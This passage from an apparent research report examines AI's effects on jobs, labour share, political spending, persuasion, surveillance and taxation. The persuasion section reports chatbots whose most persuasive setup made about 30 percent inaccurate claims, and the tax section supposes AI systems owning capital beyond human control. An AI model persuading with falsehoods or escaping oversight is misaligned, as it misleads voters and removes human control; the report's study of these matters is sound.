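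There was no effect even though many workers used chatbots. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93 percent of workers had tried them at work and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Eighty-five percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. An accountant who finishes a report an hour early and starts the next one works the same hours for the same salary.

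Some chatbot users changed occupation, and their pay grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people enter fields where they lack expertise. But people tend to change occupation when they find better-paid work, so chatbots may not have caused the faster pay growth.

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If AI were replacing beginners, the decline would probably be concentrated where employers had adopted it. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause of the decline in the period up to the end of 2024.

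The study has limits. About 40 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them anyway, so the comparison group included many AI users, which would make any effect look smaller. The study could also miss firms that stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, before they have introduced any. Only about a fifth of the people invited to the survey answered.

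### Why the Danish and US results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different people. A comparison of pay among people who use chatbots at work leaves out graduates who were never hired. The Danish workplace data do cover hiring, but the headline result on pay is for workers of all ages. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the workforce, so a large fall in their employment barely changes the average.

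Jobs that firms never offer are harder to observe than jobs they cut. If an insurer dismisses 50 claims handlers, researchers can count them, but if it doesn't replace those who retire, its records show only ordinary departures. The people it would have hired are scattered among other employers, universities and the unemployed. However, one Californian study of unemployment claims found some evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers exposed to AI, so the effect may not stay limited to hiring.

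The studies also cover different years. The Danish records end in December 2024, just as the US decline was becoming clear in the estimates that account for how well firms were doing. Growiec and colleagues attribute the modest economic effects of AI so far partly to slow adoption, since firms have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a new tool. A Danish study with records from 2026 would test the US finding much better than the current one does.

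### The labour share in European regions

None of the studies above measures what owners receive. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) do so in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, testing whether the labour share of income fell more where inventors patented more AI, allowing for investment, other research, population change and market concentration. Their sample covers 238 regions in 21 countries, according to *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* (Minniti, Prettner and colleagues, 2026).

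Each doubling of AI patenting was associated with a fall of 0.5 to 1.6 percent in the labour share. These are percentages of the share itself, so a 1 percent fall would take the average share from 52 to about 51.5 percent. In total, AI may have lowered the labour share by an estimated 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points. The direction fits the second step of the chain, but the estimated effect is small.

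Patents show where people invent AI rather than where employers use it. A program that a company patents in Munich may replace clerks in Porto, and their lost wages would then count as evidence against the supposed effect. The trends Minniti and colleagues describe also run only from 2000 to 2017, so the estimates are weak evidence about the effects of today's chatbots.

### The US labour share since 2000

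Workers received 53.0 percent of the output of US businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That figure is preliminary, and a revision was due on 8 December. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 52.8 percent for the second quarter. The bureau must since have raised that figure, because otherwise 53.0 percent would not be a record low.

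The decline began long before generative AI. Crosby gives a labour share of 63.9 percent for early 2000, more than 22 years before ChatGPT. Later revisions may have changed the exact size of the fall, but they are too small to account for a drop of around ten percentage points. Minniti and colleagues list globalisation, weaker trade unions and population change among the causes that economists have proposed. They also cite a 2014 study that attributed about half of the worldwide decline since the 1980s to investment goods becoming cheaper as computers and information technology improved. Earlier kinds of automation may therefore have played a large part.

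Pay has continued to rise while the labour share has fallen. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay grew by 1.0 percent after inflation, less than the 2.1 percent growth in output per hour.

AI's effect on these totals is hard to isolate. Nvidia's profits lower the labour share, for example, while OpenAI's losses raise it. Some of the income that doesn't go to workers also pays for replacing old equipment, so it isn't profit. As companies buy more AI chips, which soon become outdated, the labour share could fall without owners gaining by the same amount.

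### Inequality among workers and between workers and owners

AI could make wages more equal and still shift income to owners. Suppose a small firm produces $200,000 a year, of which an accountant earns $80,000, a cleaner $40,000 and the owner $80,000. With AI, output rises to $220,000 and the accountant's pay falls to $70,000, while the cleaner's stays the same. The accountant now earns 1.75 times as much as the cleaner instead of twice as much, but the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent and the owner's income rises to $110,000.

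In Europe, AI patenting was associated with lower income shares for workers at all levels of education, but the effect was larger for high- and medium-skilled workers, mainly through their pay. In a later paper, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) estimate that AI reduced the wage costs of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled ones by nearly 7 percent, with pay and employment each contributing about half.

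Experiments suggest that AI can also narrow gaps within an occupation. In one that Barr describes, professionals did writing tasks 40 percent faster with AI, the quality of their work improved by 18 percent, and those who had done worst without AI gained the most. But access is uneven. In a Federal Reserve survey, 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with at most a high school degree. If AI mainly helps the people who use it, that difference could widen wage gaps again.

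Wage statistics also leave out people without wages. If firms stop hiring beginners, pay among those still employed may look more equal because the lowest-paid positions have disappeared. To know whether AI reduces inequality among workers, researchers therefore need to count the people who were never hired.

### What present data can say about transformative AI

The evidence supports a modest version of the chain's second step. Some young Americans probably have fewer job openings because of AI, and the labour share is at a record low for reasons that mostly predate AI. No study here shows that AI has reduced average pay across the economy.

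Stable pay today is weak evidence about how transformative AI would affect the labour share, because it is consistent both with models in which that share eventually collapses and with models in which it doesn't. A decline in entry-level hiring is also ambiguous, because it could be the start of general automation or an adjustment like those that followed earlier technologies, after which employment and pay recovered.

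In 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. By June 2026, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11 percent at ADP's client firms. Amodei's forecast period had up to four years left.

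## Cases and experiments on AI and political influence

A fortune gives its owner political power only if the owner spends some of it on politics, the spending changes who wins elections or what officials do, and laws or decisions change as a result. AI might also give people power more directly, by helping them persuade voters or identify protesters. By late 2026 AI companies and their investors had become large political donors, but there was little evidence that their money had changed election results or laws. The clearest evidence that AI strengthens people who already hold power came from China, where the main beneficiary was the government.

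### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

US law lets a person give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, but a super PAC, a group that campaigns for or against candidates independently of them, can take and spend any amount. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterm elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, spent $445.5 million, more than five times as much, and most of it went to support Republicans, according to *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026).

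Two networks with opposing aims dominated the AI spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Such a gift can still free up other donors' money for campaigning.

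The $79 million excludes much of the industry's political spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors, including to groups that don't disclose their donors. Companies also spend on state politics. Meta has funded super PACs in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

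The largest sums went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where one candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. The table shows the AI money in that race and in four closely watched general-election races.

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
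| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (Republican) | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st, House | $0.6 million for Flint (Republican) | – | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th, House | $0.3 million for Moskowitz (Democrat) | $0.9 million for Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $0.3 million for Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

The side with more AI money lost four of the five races. The exception was Nebraska, where the cryptocurrency industry also spent almost $13.5 million against Ricketts' opponent.

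Leading the Future got the election result it wanted in New York, but perhaps not the policy it wanted. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used her support from AI super PACs against her by calling her "Data Center Darline".

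The industry was trying to buy influence when AI was unpopular. On election night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75 percent of people had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

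### Why winning doesn't prove influence

Super PACs often publicize the share of their candidates who won. A group that backs 90 certain winners and 10 candidates with an even chance can expect 95 wins even if its advertisements change no votes.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for the AI super PACs, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Safe races made up 61 percent of the races in which crypto and AI super PACs spent money, but received only 18 percent of the money, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). White thinks the groups spend these small sums to reward loyalty and raise their win rates.

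The Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown's Senate races show how hard it is to attribute a result to money, even in a close race. Crypto groups spent $40 million on the 2024 race, which Brown lost, and Fairshake claimed credit for his defeat. The groups spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate in 2026, and he won. Republicans did well nationally in 2024 and Democrats won both chambers in 2026, so the national mood may explain both results better than the spending.

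A defeat doesn't prove that the money was useless either, since Graham might have lost by more without it. Experiments that contact some voters and not others can separate the effect of campaigning from everything else. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 such experiments and found an average effect of zero on whom people voted for in general elections. Campaigns can have more effect in primaries, where the candidates all belong to the same party and voters can't rely on party labels. The large sums spent against Bores therefore made more sense in a primary than they would in November, although this doesn't show that they defeated him.

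The groups may also be trying to influence other politicians more than to win any one seat. If a legislator drops an AI bill after seeing what happened to Bores, the spending has influenced policy without changing a vote in that legislator's district. White argues that Fairshake's leverage depends largely on legislators' fear of becoming targets. Fortune (2026) reports that in the Illinois primaries, advertisements from AI and crypto groups rarely mentioned their own industries and instead promised to fight President Trump. This fits the deterrence explanation, because few voters would have learned anything about AI policy from the advertisements, but the candidates knew who had paid for them. A proper test would compare the votes on AI bills of legislators who had reason to fear the groups with those of similar colleagues who did not. Until someone runs that test, deterrence is only a plausible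 inference.

### Lobbying and access

Lobbyists can influence officials whoever wins an election. Eleven large technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying the federal government in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than a year earlier, according to Issue One (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million in the second quarter, a record for each. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

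More than 3,500 people lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. The figure counts everyone who reported lobbying on AI at least once, so someone who lobbied for one afternoon on hospital software would count as much as a full-time lobbyist for OpenAI.

These sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Anthropic spent about 17 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue that quarter. If it had spent 1 percent of its revenue, it would have spent $116 million in three months, far more than the eleven companies and their associations together spent in six months. Present records therefore can't show what AI companies could achieve if they seriously tried to dominate politics.

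The timing of lobbying also makes its effects hard to measure. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links a third-quarter jump in spending to the prospect of tighter regulation. If companies lobby most when they are in political trouble, heavy lobbying will often accompany laws they dislike, even if the lobbying softened those laws.

There is experimental evidence that political donors get more access to policymakers. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often for the donors. These were ordinary local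 donors, so the result probably understates the access of someone who can give $25 million. But the experiment only measured who got a meeting, and a legislator can meet a donor and still vote against the donor's wishes.

### Whether policy follows the preferences of the rich

The best-known study of how wealth affects policy predates modern AI. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed US policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each policy. They compared the views of people with average incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups. The government adopted a proposed change about 18 percent of the time when a fifth of the affluent favoured it, and about 45 percent of the time when four fifths did. The views of average citizens made almost no difference once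 Gilens and Page accounted for those of the affluent and the interest groups.

Critics reply that the middle class and the affluent mostly want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 policies. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of those and the middle class on 47 percent. Such frequent agreement also makes it statistically difficult to tell which group the government is following.

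Gilens and Page could fairly answer that average citizens have no power of their own if they get what they want only because the rich want it too. That would matter a great deal if AI made the two groups' interests diverge, for example over how heavily to tax capital. Still, the critics' count makes the claim of rule by the rich look exaggerated for the period studied. Neither side measured the influence of billionaires, because both used the 90th income percentile to represent the rich.

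Blocking a policy also appears to be easier than passing one, since in these figures even changes that the affluent strongly favoured failed more often than not. AI companies that only want to prevent regulation would have this advantage. Leading the Future does not fully share it, because the national rulebook it wants would require Congress to pass a law.

Krugman argues that the United States is already so unequal that AI will do more damage there than it would have in the 1950s. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), he describes the concentration of wealth as both a cause and an effect of policies such as low taxes on capital. If that is right, studies of how wealth affects policy will be hard to interpret, because part of the correlation comes from policy's effect on wealth.

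### Chatbots that change opinions

AI's owners could influence politics without donating money if they could use AI to change people's minds. Researchers have tested whether AI can do this with randomised experiments, which isolate a cause much better than election results do.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to AI models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of people a model had tried to persuade with those of a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, moved opinions about 40 percent more than a short written message from the same model. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had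 initially disagreed.

The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the setups that produced more claims also tended to produce more false ones, and in the most persuasive setup about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

Choosing a candidate is a harder test of AI persuasion, because most voters already have firm views about famous politicians. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. In the US, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.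 The effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

Those point shifts don't necessarily change votes, since a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale still votes for Trump. Participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a campaign has to get people to open a chatbot and keep talking to it. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

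*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. But it also finds that traditional campaigning is much easier to scale up. This may change as more people ask chatbots about politics of their own accord, since a company that slanted its chatbot's answers would not have to pay to reach them.

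The experiments show that AI can change stated opinions, and that some of the change lasts for weeks. They don't show that this power belongs mainly to the rich. In Hackenburg's study, extra training made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a small campaign could use a persuasive model too. Opposing campaigns might then partly cancel each other out. The owners of the most popular chatbots would still reach more people, an advantage that none of these experiments measured.

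### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether AI helps an authoritarian government stay in power. They matched 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. In the quarter after unrest, local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras.

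It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because places that buy a lot of surveillance differ in other ways from places that don't. In a quasi-experiment, Beraja and colleagues used random variation in the weather, which affects whether people gather outside but which local officials don't control. Weather that usually increases protest increased it less in places that had already bought a lot of facial-recognition AI. The conclusion held after they accounted for local wealth, which they needed to check because richer cities might both buy more AI and have fewer protests.

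Government purchases of surveillance technology helped suppress unrest and also helped the suppliers grow. Companies that won facial-recognition contracts produced about 49 percent more software products in the two years after the contract than before it, including products for commercial customers.

The study comes closest to showing that AI itself can increase political power. But its data on unrest come from news reports, so if officials who buy more cameras also censor more news, protests may only appear to decline. The estimate of suppression is also indirect, as the researchers acknowledge. The study provides no evidence that the suppliers gained control over the government. Political power helped create AI wealth, which is the reverse of the fourth step in the chain.

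### Six government systems

Surveillance AI is not limited to authoritarian countries. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems in countries with very different governments:

- Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in the United Kingdom
- SlimmeCheck, which screened welfare applications in the Netherlands
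- Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants as targets
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in China's Xinjiang region
- Sfera, which recognises faces in the Moscow metro

The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea and purchase to testing, oversight and current use. They looked for features that contribute to what they call authoritarian practices, such as weaker accountability or pre-emptive intimidation, which can also occur in democracies. They had expected these features to differ significantly between kinds of government, but found them in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. These features include police using data that other agencies had collected for administrative purposes, and staff disregarding the rules on human oversight.

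Sania and colleagues also found that dividing a system among many organisations doesn't necessarily make it safer. A security agency that runs the whole system itself may escape formal oversight. But if a company supplies the cameras, a town pays for them and police elsewhere search the records, each can blame the others when something goes wrong. Spreading control of AI among more people may therefore not be enough to prevent abuse.

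The study can identify how such systems weaken accountability, but not how often they do. The researchers chose systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control that had enough public documentation in English, so the six are not a representative sample of government AI. They also compared the systems without regard to scale or purpose, so a weak safeguard found in both London and Xinjiang does not necessarily do similar harm in both. The Dutch case gives some grounds for optimism. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that the city tested its system for bias, found some in a pilot and abandoned the project.

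### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that AI wealth does not yet give companies power over governments. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) describes how the dispute began.

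The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army that relies on a model has reason to worry if the supplier can change the model's behavior. Anthropic argued that a company may set limits on the use of its product, and say so publicly, without the government punishing it.

Courts have disagreed on the question. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

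Besides the designation, the government could use export controls to pressure Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department imposed controls that led to the company's models going offline and left it scrambling to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

These cases are strong evidence that in 2026 a US administration could still impose heavy costs on one of the world's most valuable AI companies. The costs did not cripple Anthropic, which still completed its record share listing in November. The dispute is less reassuring about the risk of officials using AI to seize power, because the government used its power to resist limits on its own use of the technology. A supplier's refusal to help with mass surveillance would be one of the few checks left if AI replaced the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse.

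## Taxes on AI income and wealth: models and past experience

If AI makes a few owners very rich, a government can tax them and share out the money. How well this works depends on what the tax applies to, because owners can move some assets abroad, hide others and invest less in the rest. Economic models favour different taxes at different stages of automation. The evidence on wealth taxes comes from places where most adults still work.

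### Why wage taxes bring in less

If wages make up 60 percent of national income, a 30 percent tax on wages raises 18 percent of national income. If wages fall to 20 percent of national income, the same tax raises 6 percent.

The government could raise the rate, but people work less when they keep less of their pay, so revenue has a ceiling. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive it as a share of output:

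(1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is the capital share, and ε is the percentage increase in work when the share of pay that people keep rises by 1 percent. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 50 percent of output when the capital share is a third, 26 percent when it is 70 percent, and 5 percent when it is 95 percent. All US taxes together now raise about 25 percent of output. With a capital share of 70 percent, wage taxes could barely replace them, and only at a rate of about 83 percent.

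The ceiling is a share of output, so revenue in dollars would not necessarily fall. If output doubled while the labour share halved, a wage tax would raise as much as before. The economist Matthew Weinzierl makes a similar point in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), a comment on an earlier draft. The government could still pay for the same schools, but it would get almost nothing from the growth in capital income, no matter how many people had lost their jobs.

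### Ten people and a 30 percent tax

Suppose ten people share an income of 100. One owns the machines and receives 91, and the others receive 1 each, so the Gini coefficient is 0.81. A 30 percent tax on all income raises 30, which the government splits equally, paying each person 3. The owner ends up with 66.7 and the others with 3.7 each, and the Gini coefficient falls to 0.57.

The owner may react, however. The table shows what people have after the tax and the payment in each case.

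| Reaction | Owner | Each of the others | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 91 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Tax, and the owner does nothing | 66.7 | 3.7 | 0.57 |
| Owner hides 30 of income abroad | 74.8 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| Owner invests less and earns only 71 before tax | 52.1 | 3.1 | 0.55 |
| Owner emigrates and takes the capital along | – | 1 | 0 |

When the owner invests less or leaves, inequality within the country falls further, but the other nine are worse off than if the owner had stayed and paid. The Gini coefficient alone is therefore a poor test of a tax. Growiec and colleagues similarly point out that inequality within a country that imports its AI may be lower when foreigners own the AI, but only because the income has gone abroad.

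Growiec and colleagues also write that a basic income on its own leaves inequality unchanged, since an equal payment doesn't alter the differences between incomes. This is true only of absolute gaps. Suppose a foreign donor gave each of the ten people 3. The owner would still have 90 more than anyone else, and the variance of incomes would stay at 729. But the average income would rise from 10 to 13, so the gap would be smaller relative to the average, and the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.81 to 0.62. Growiec and colleagues concede in a footnote that the Gini coefficient changes slightly, but the change here is large. Even their own measure, the variance of incomes after dividing each by the average, would fall from 7.3 to 4.3. They are right, though, that it matters who pays. If everyone paid 0.5 in tax and got 0.5 back, incomes would stay the same.

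### Consumption taxes while people do the consuming

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do nearly all the work, but people remain the main consumers. For that stage they favour a consumption tax, such as the value-added tax that most rich countries already have.

A consumption tax applies to what people spend, wherever the money came from. At a rate of 25 percent, someone needs $125 to buy goods worth $100. This tax is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth, so people who already have savings bear part of it.

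Unlike a tax on capital income, a consumption tax doesn't penalise people for waiting to spend their money. If someone invests $100 at 5 percent for 30 years, it grows to $432. A 30 percent tax on each year's return reduces that to $281, a loss of 35 percent, while someone who invests for one year loses 1.4 percent. A consumption tax at a constant rate takes the same share from both.

Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to replace all US taxes. In their model of an economy without labour, a government could make everyone's consumption nearly equal by setting an extremely high rate and distributing the revenue equally. In practice, people would start avoiding the tax at much lower rates, by buying from sellers who don't report their sales or by washing dishes by hand because the tax made dishwashers too expensive. If such problems kept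 the rate low, Korinek and Lockwood would accept a tax on capital income as a second-best solution.

A consumption tax also does little to limit the political power that comes with wealth. An owner with $10 billion who spends $20 million a year pays tax only on the $20 million, and can use the rest to buy companies or finance campaigns. The model measures the benefits of a policy by what people consume, so it leaves out the influence that an unspent fortune can bring.

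### Taxes on tokens, robots and compute

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists who would pay each kind of tax, such as data-centre operators, chip importers or employers. But whoever pays the government may pass on the cost. If a token tax adds $1 to the cost of a $10 service and the AI company raises its price to $11, the customer bears the tax. If customers can switch to a free open model, the company may have to bear it.

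*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would use a tax on AI tokens to pay for work in housing construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only the tokens that consumers use. Taxing businesses' tokens may reduce economic output. For example, a bakery that has to pay tax on the AI that does its accounts may go back to a slower method. But exempting businesses would remove a large part of the revenue, since companies are among the AI developers' biggest customers.

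Tokens are also hard to count fairly. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked how anyone would identify one token or one robot. Different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so a developer could lower its tax by using fewer, longer ones. Users could avoid the tax by running an open model on their own computers.

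A robot tax applies to owning or operating a machine, so firms could try to avoid it by calling the machine something else. Korinek and Lockwood think it would discourage useful investment in the first stage. They mention one argument in its favour, from a 2025 paper by Korinek and Stiglitz: taxing machines that replace workers gives inventors a reason to develop tools that help workers instead. This argument no longer applies once human labour has lost most of its value, because such tools then have little to improve.

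Compute is easier to find, because data centres are large and use a great deal of electricity. The US Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (August 2026) would tax data-centre operators at a low single-digit percentage of their revenue. Much of the proposal concerns avoidance. A company that runs its own AI in its own data centre sells no computing, so it has no revenue to tax. For the largest operators, the staff would therefore calculate a minimum revenue from the data centre's costs plus a profit margin. They would also tax services that data centres in space provide to US customers, but they have not decided how to treat data centres in other countries, which are a more immediate way to avoid the tax.

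### Who bears a tax on capital

A tax on capital income applies to profits, dividends and interest. When a government first introduces one, the owners bear it because they can't move existing assets such as data centres, but new investment can go elsewhere. If investors can earn 5 percent after tax abroad, a project in a country that taxes returns at 30 percent has to earn about 7.1 percent before tax to compete. Fewer projects earn that much, so workers have less equipment and earn less, while investors still get 5 percent after tax. The main objection to such taxes is therefore that workers can end up bearing them.

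The objection depends on capital and labour being complements. When machines are perfect substitutes for people, as in the earlier example, ten times as much capital leaves the wage unchanged, so less capital would not lower it. Korinek and Lockwood likewise note that once AI dominates the economy, more capital no longer raises most people's earnings.

Even if wages fall, the loss matters less when wages are already a small part of income. Suppose nine workers earn 7 each, roughly as in today's economy, and an owner earns 37 from capital. A 30 percent tax on the owner's income, shared equally among all ten, gives each person 1.1, so the workers lose if their wages fall by more than 16 percent. If the workers instead earn 1 each and the owner 91, the same tax gives each person 2.7, and the workers gain even if their wages disappear. This is a good reason to tax capital more heavily as the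 labour share falls, but not a reason to do so while most people still live on wages.

Capital could still leave the country, which would reduce the payments. Companies can also move profits without moving equipment. For example, an AI company could transfer the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a tax haven and pay that subsidiary to use the model, which would reduce its taxable profit at home. Growiec and colleagues therefore think that capital taxes would often need international cooperation.

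### Taxing only the rent

A tax on rent avoids much of this problem because it leaves the investor the normal return. The airport café in the earlier example makes $40,000 a year, of which $33,000 is rent. If the government takes half of the rent, the owner keeps $23,500. The owner bears the tax but has no reason to close, because $23,500 is still more than three times the $7,000 that made the café worth opening.

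The hard part of taxing rent is identifying it. In theory, a government can do this with a cash-flow tax, which lets companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but not the interest on their loans. Suppose the tax rate is 50 percent and a company invests $100. The government in effect contributes $50 and later receives half of the proceeds. If the project earns only the normal return, the government earns the normal return on its $50. It earns more only if the project earns a rent.

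For this to work, the government also has to share the losses. A 30 percent tax on these terms could have meant paying OpenAI about $3 billion for its loss in the third quarter of 2026, which would be hard to defend to voters. Without such payments, the tax would discourage risky projects. If nine AI start-ups fail and one makes a fortune, that fortune may look like rent even though investors expected only a normal return across all ten.

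Land is easier to tax, because nobody can move it abroad and its supply is nearly fixed. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, orbital slots and unique datasets as possible sources of rent in an AI economy. They also suggest taxing chip producers that earn more than a normal return, as Nvidia very probably does.

### When AI systems own the capital

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems own the capital and use most of the output for their own purposes. A similar situation arises if a few human owners already consume all they want and reinvest the rest of their income. In both cases, people consume too little for a consumption tax to raise much revenue, so the government has to tax the capital itself.

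Suppose the AI systems have capital of 100, which grows to 120 in a year after they have paid for their own projects. A government that takes 4 percent of the total each year gets 4.8 in the first year and leaves 115.2 to keep growing, while one that takes 10 percent gets 12 but leaves only 108. After about 15 years, the lower rate brings in more each year. The choice of rate depends on how much people prefer income now to income later.

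In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the human discount rate, the rate at which people value the future less than the present. Economists commonly estimate it at about 4 percent a year. In one of Korinek and Lockwood's examples, where people are less willing to give up consumption now for more later, the best rate is about 11 percent. Either rate applies to the whole stock of capital, so in the example above, a 4 percent tax takes 4.8 out of a gain of 20, or about a quarter of that year's profit.

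Weinzierl asks why AI systems that humans no longer control would agree to pay taxes, as the model assumes they would. He sees little difficulty if humans are still in charge, because governments already tax dividends and corporate profits, and some lost investment would hardly matter in a very rich economy. He also argues that taxing the owners of capital helps people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that standard models leave out.

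Weinzierl worries more about people who lose their jobs in the first stage. He doubts that a basic income would be enough and suggests subsidising work instead, including work that people find meaningful but the market doesn't pay for. Korinek and Lockwood reply that payments should depend on work only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as structure in daily life, or benefits for others, such as political stability.

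### Why Growiec and colleagues rank token taxes last

Growiec and colleagues rank the policies by their long-run effect on inequality. They put universal basic capital first because it is the only policy on their list that changes who owns capital. Next they place taxes on capital or compute that fund a basic income, and a system in which companies buy permits before they build robots or data centres. These policies spread income but leave ownership concentrated. Taxes on land, energy and consumption have weaker effects, and token taxes have none in the long run.

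At first, a token tax might reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because ownership of AI software is more concentrated than ownership of capital. But in the model, software's share of income falls toward zero, so a token tax would eventually have almost nothing to tax. It would keep raising money only if a lack of competition kept software expensive.

Korinek and Lockwood judge token taxes differently because they look for taxes that raise money with the least harm to investment, and a tax on consumers' use of AI does little harm. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out how people decide to save, so their ranking can't show how much a capital tax would reduce investment. The ranking is a useful guide to which taxes will keep reducing inequality, but not to how high the rates should be.

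### Wealth taxes in Scandinavia and Switzerland

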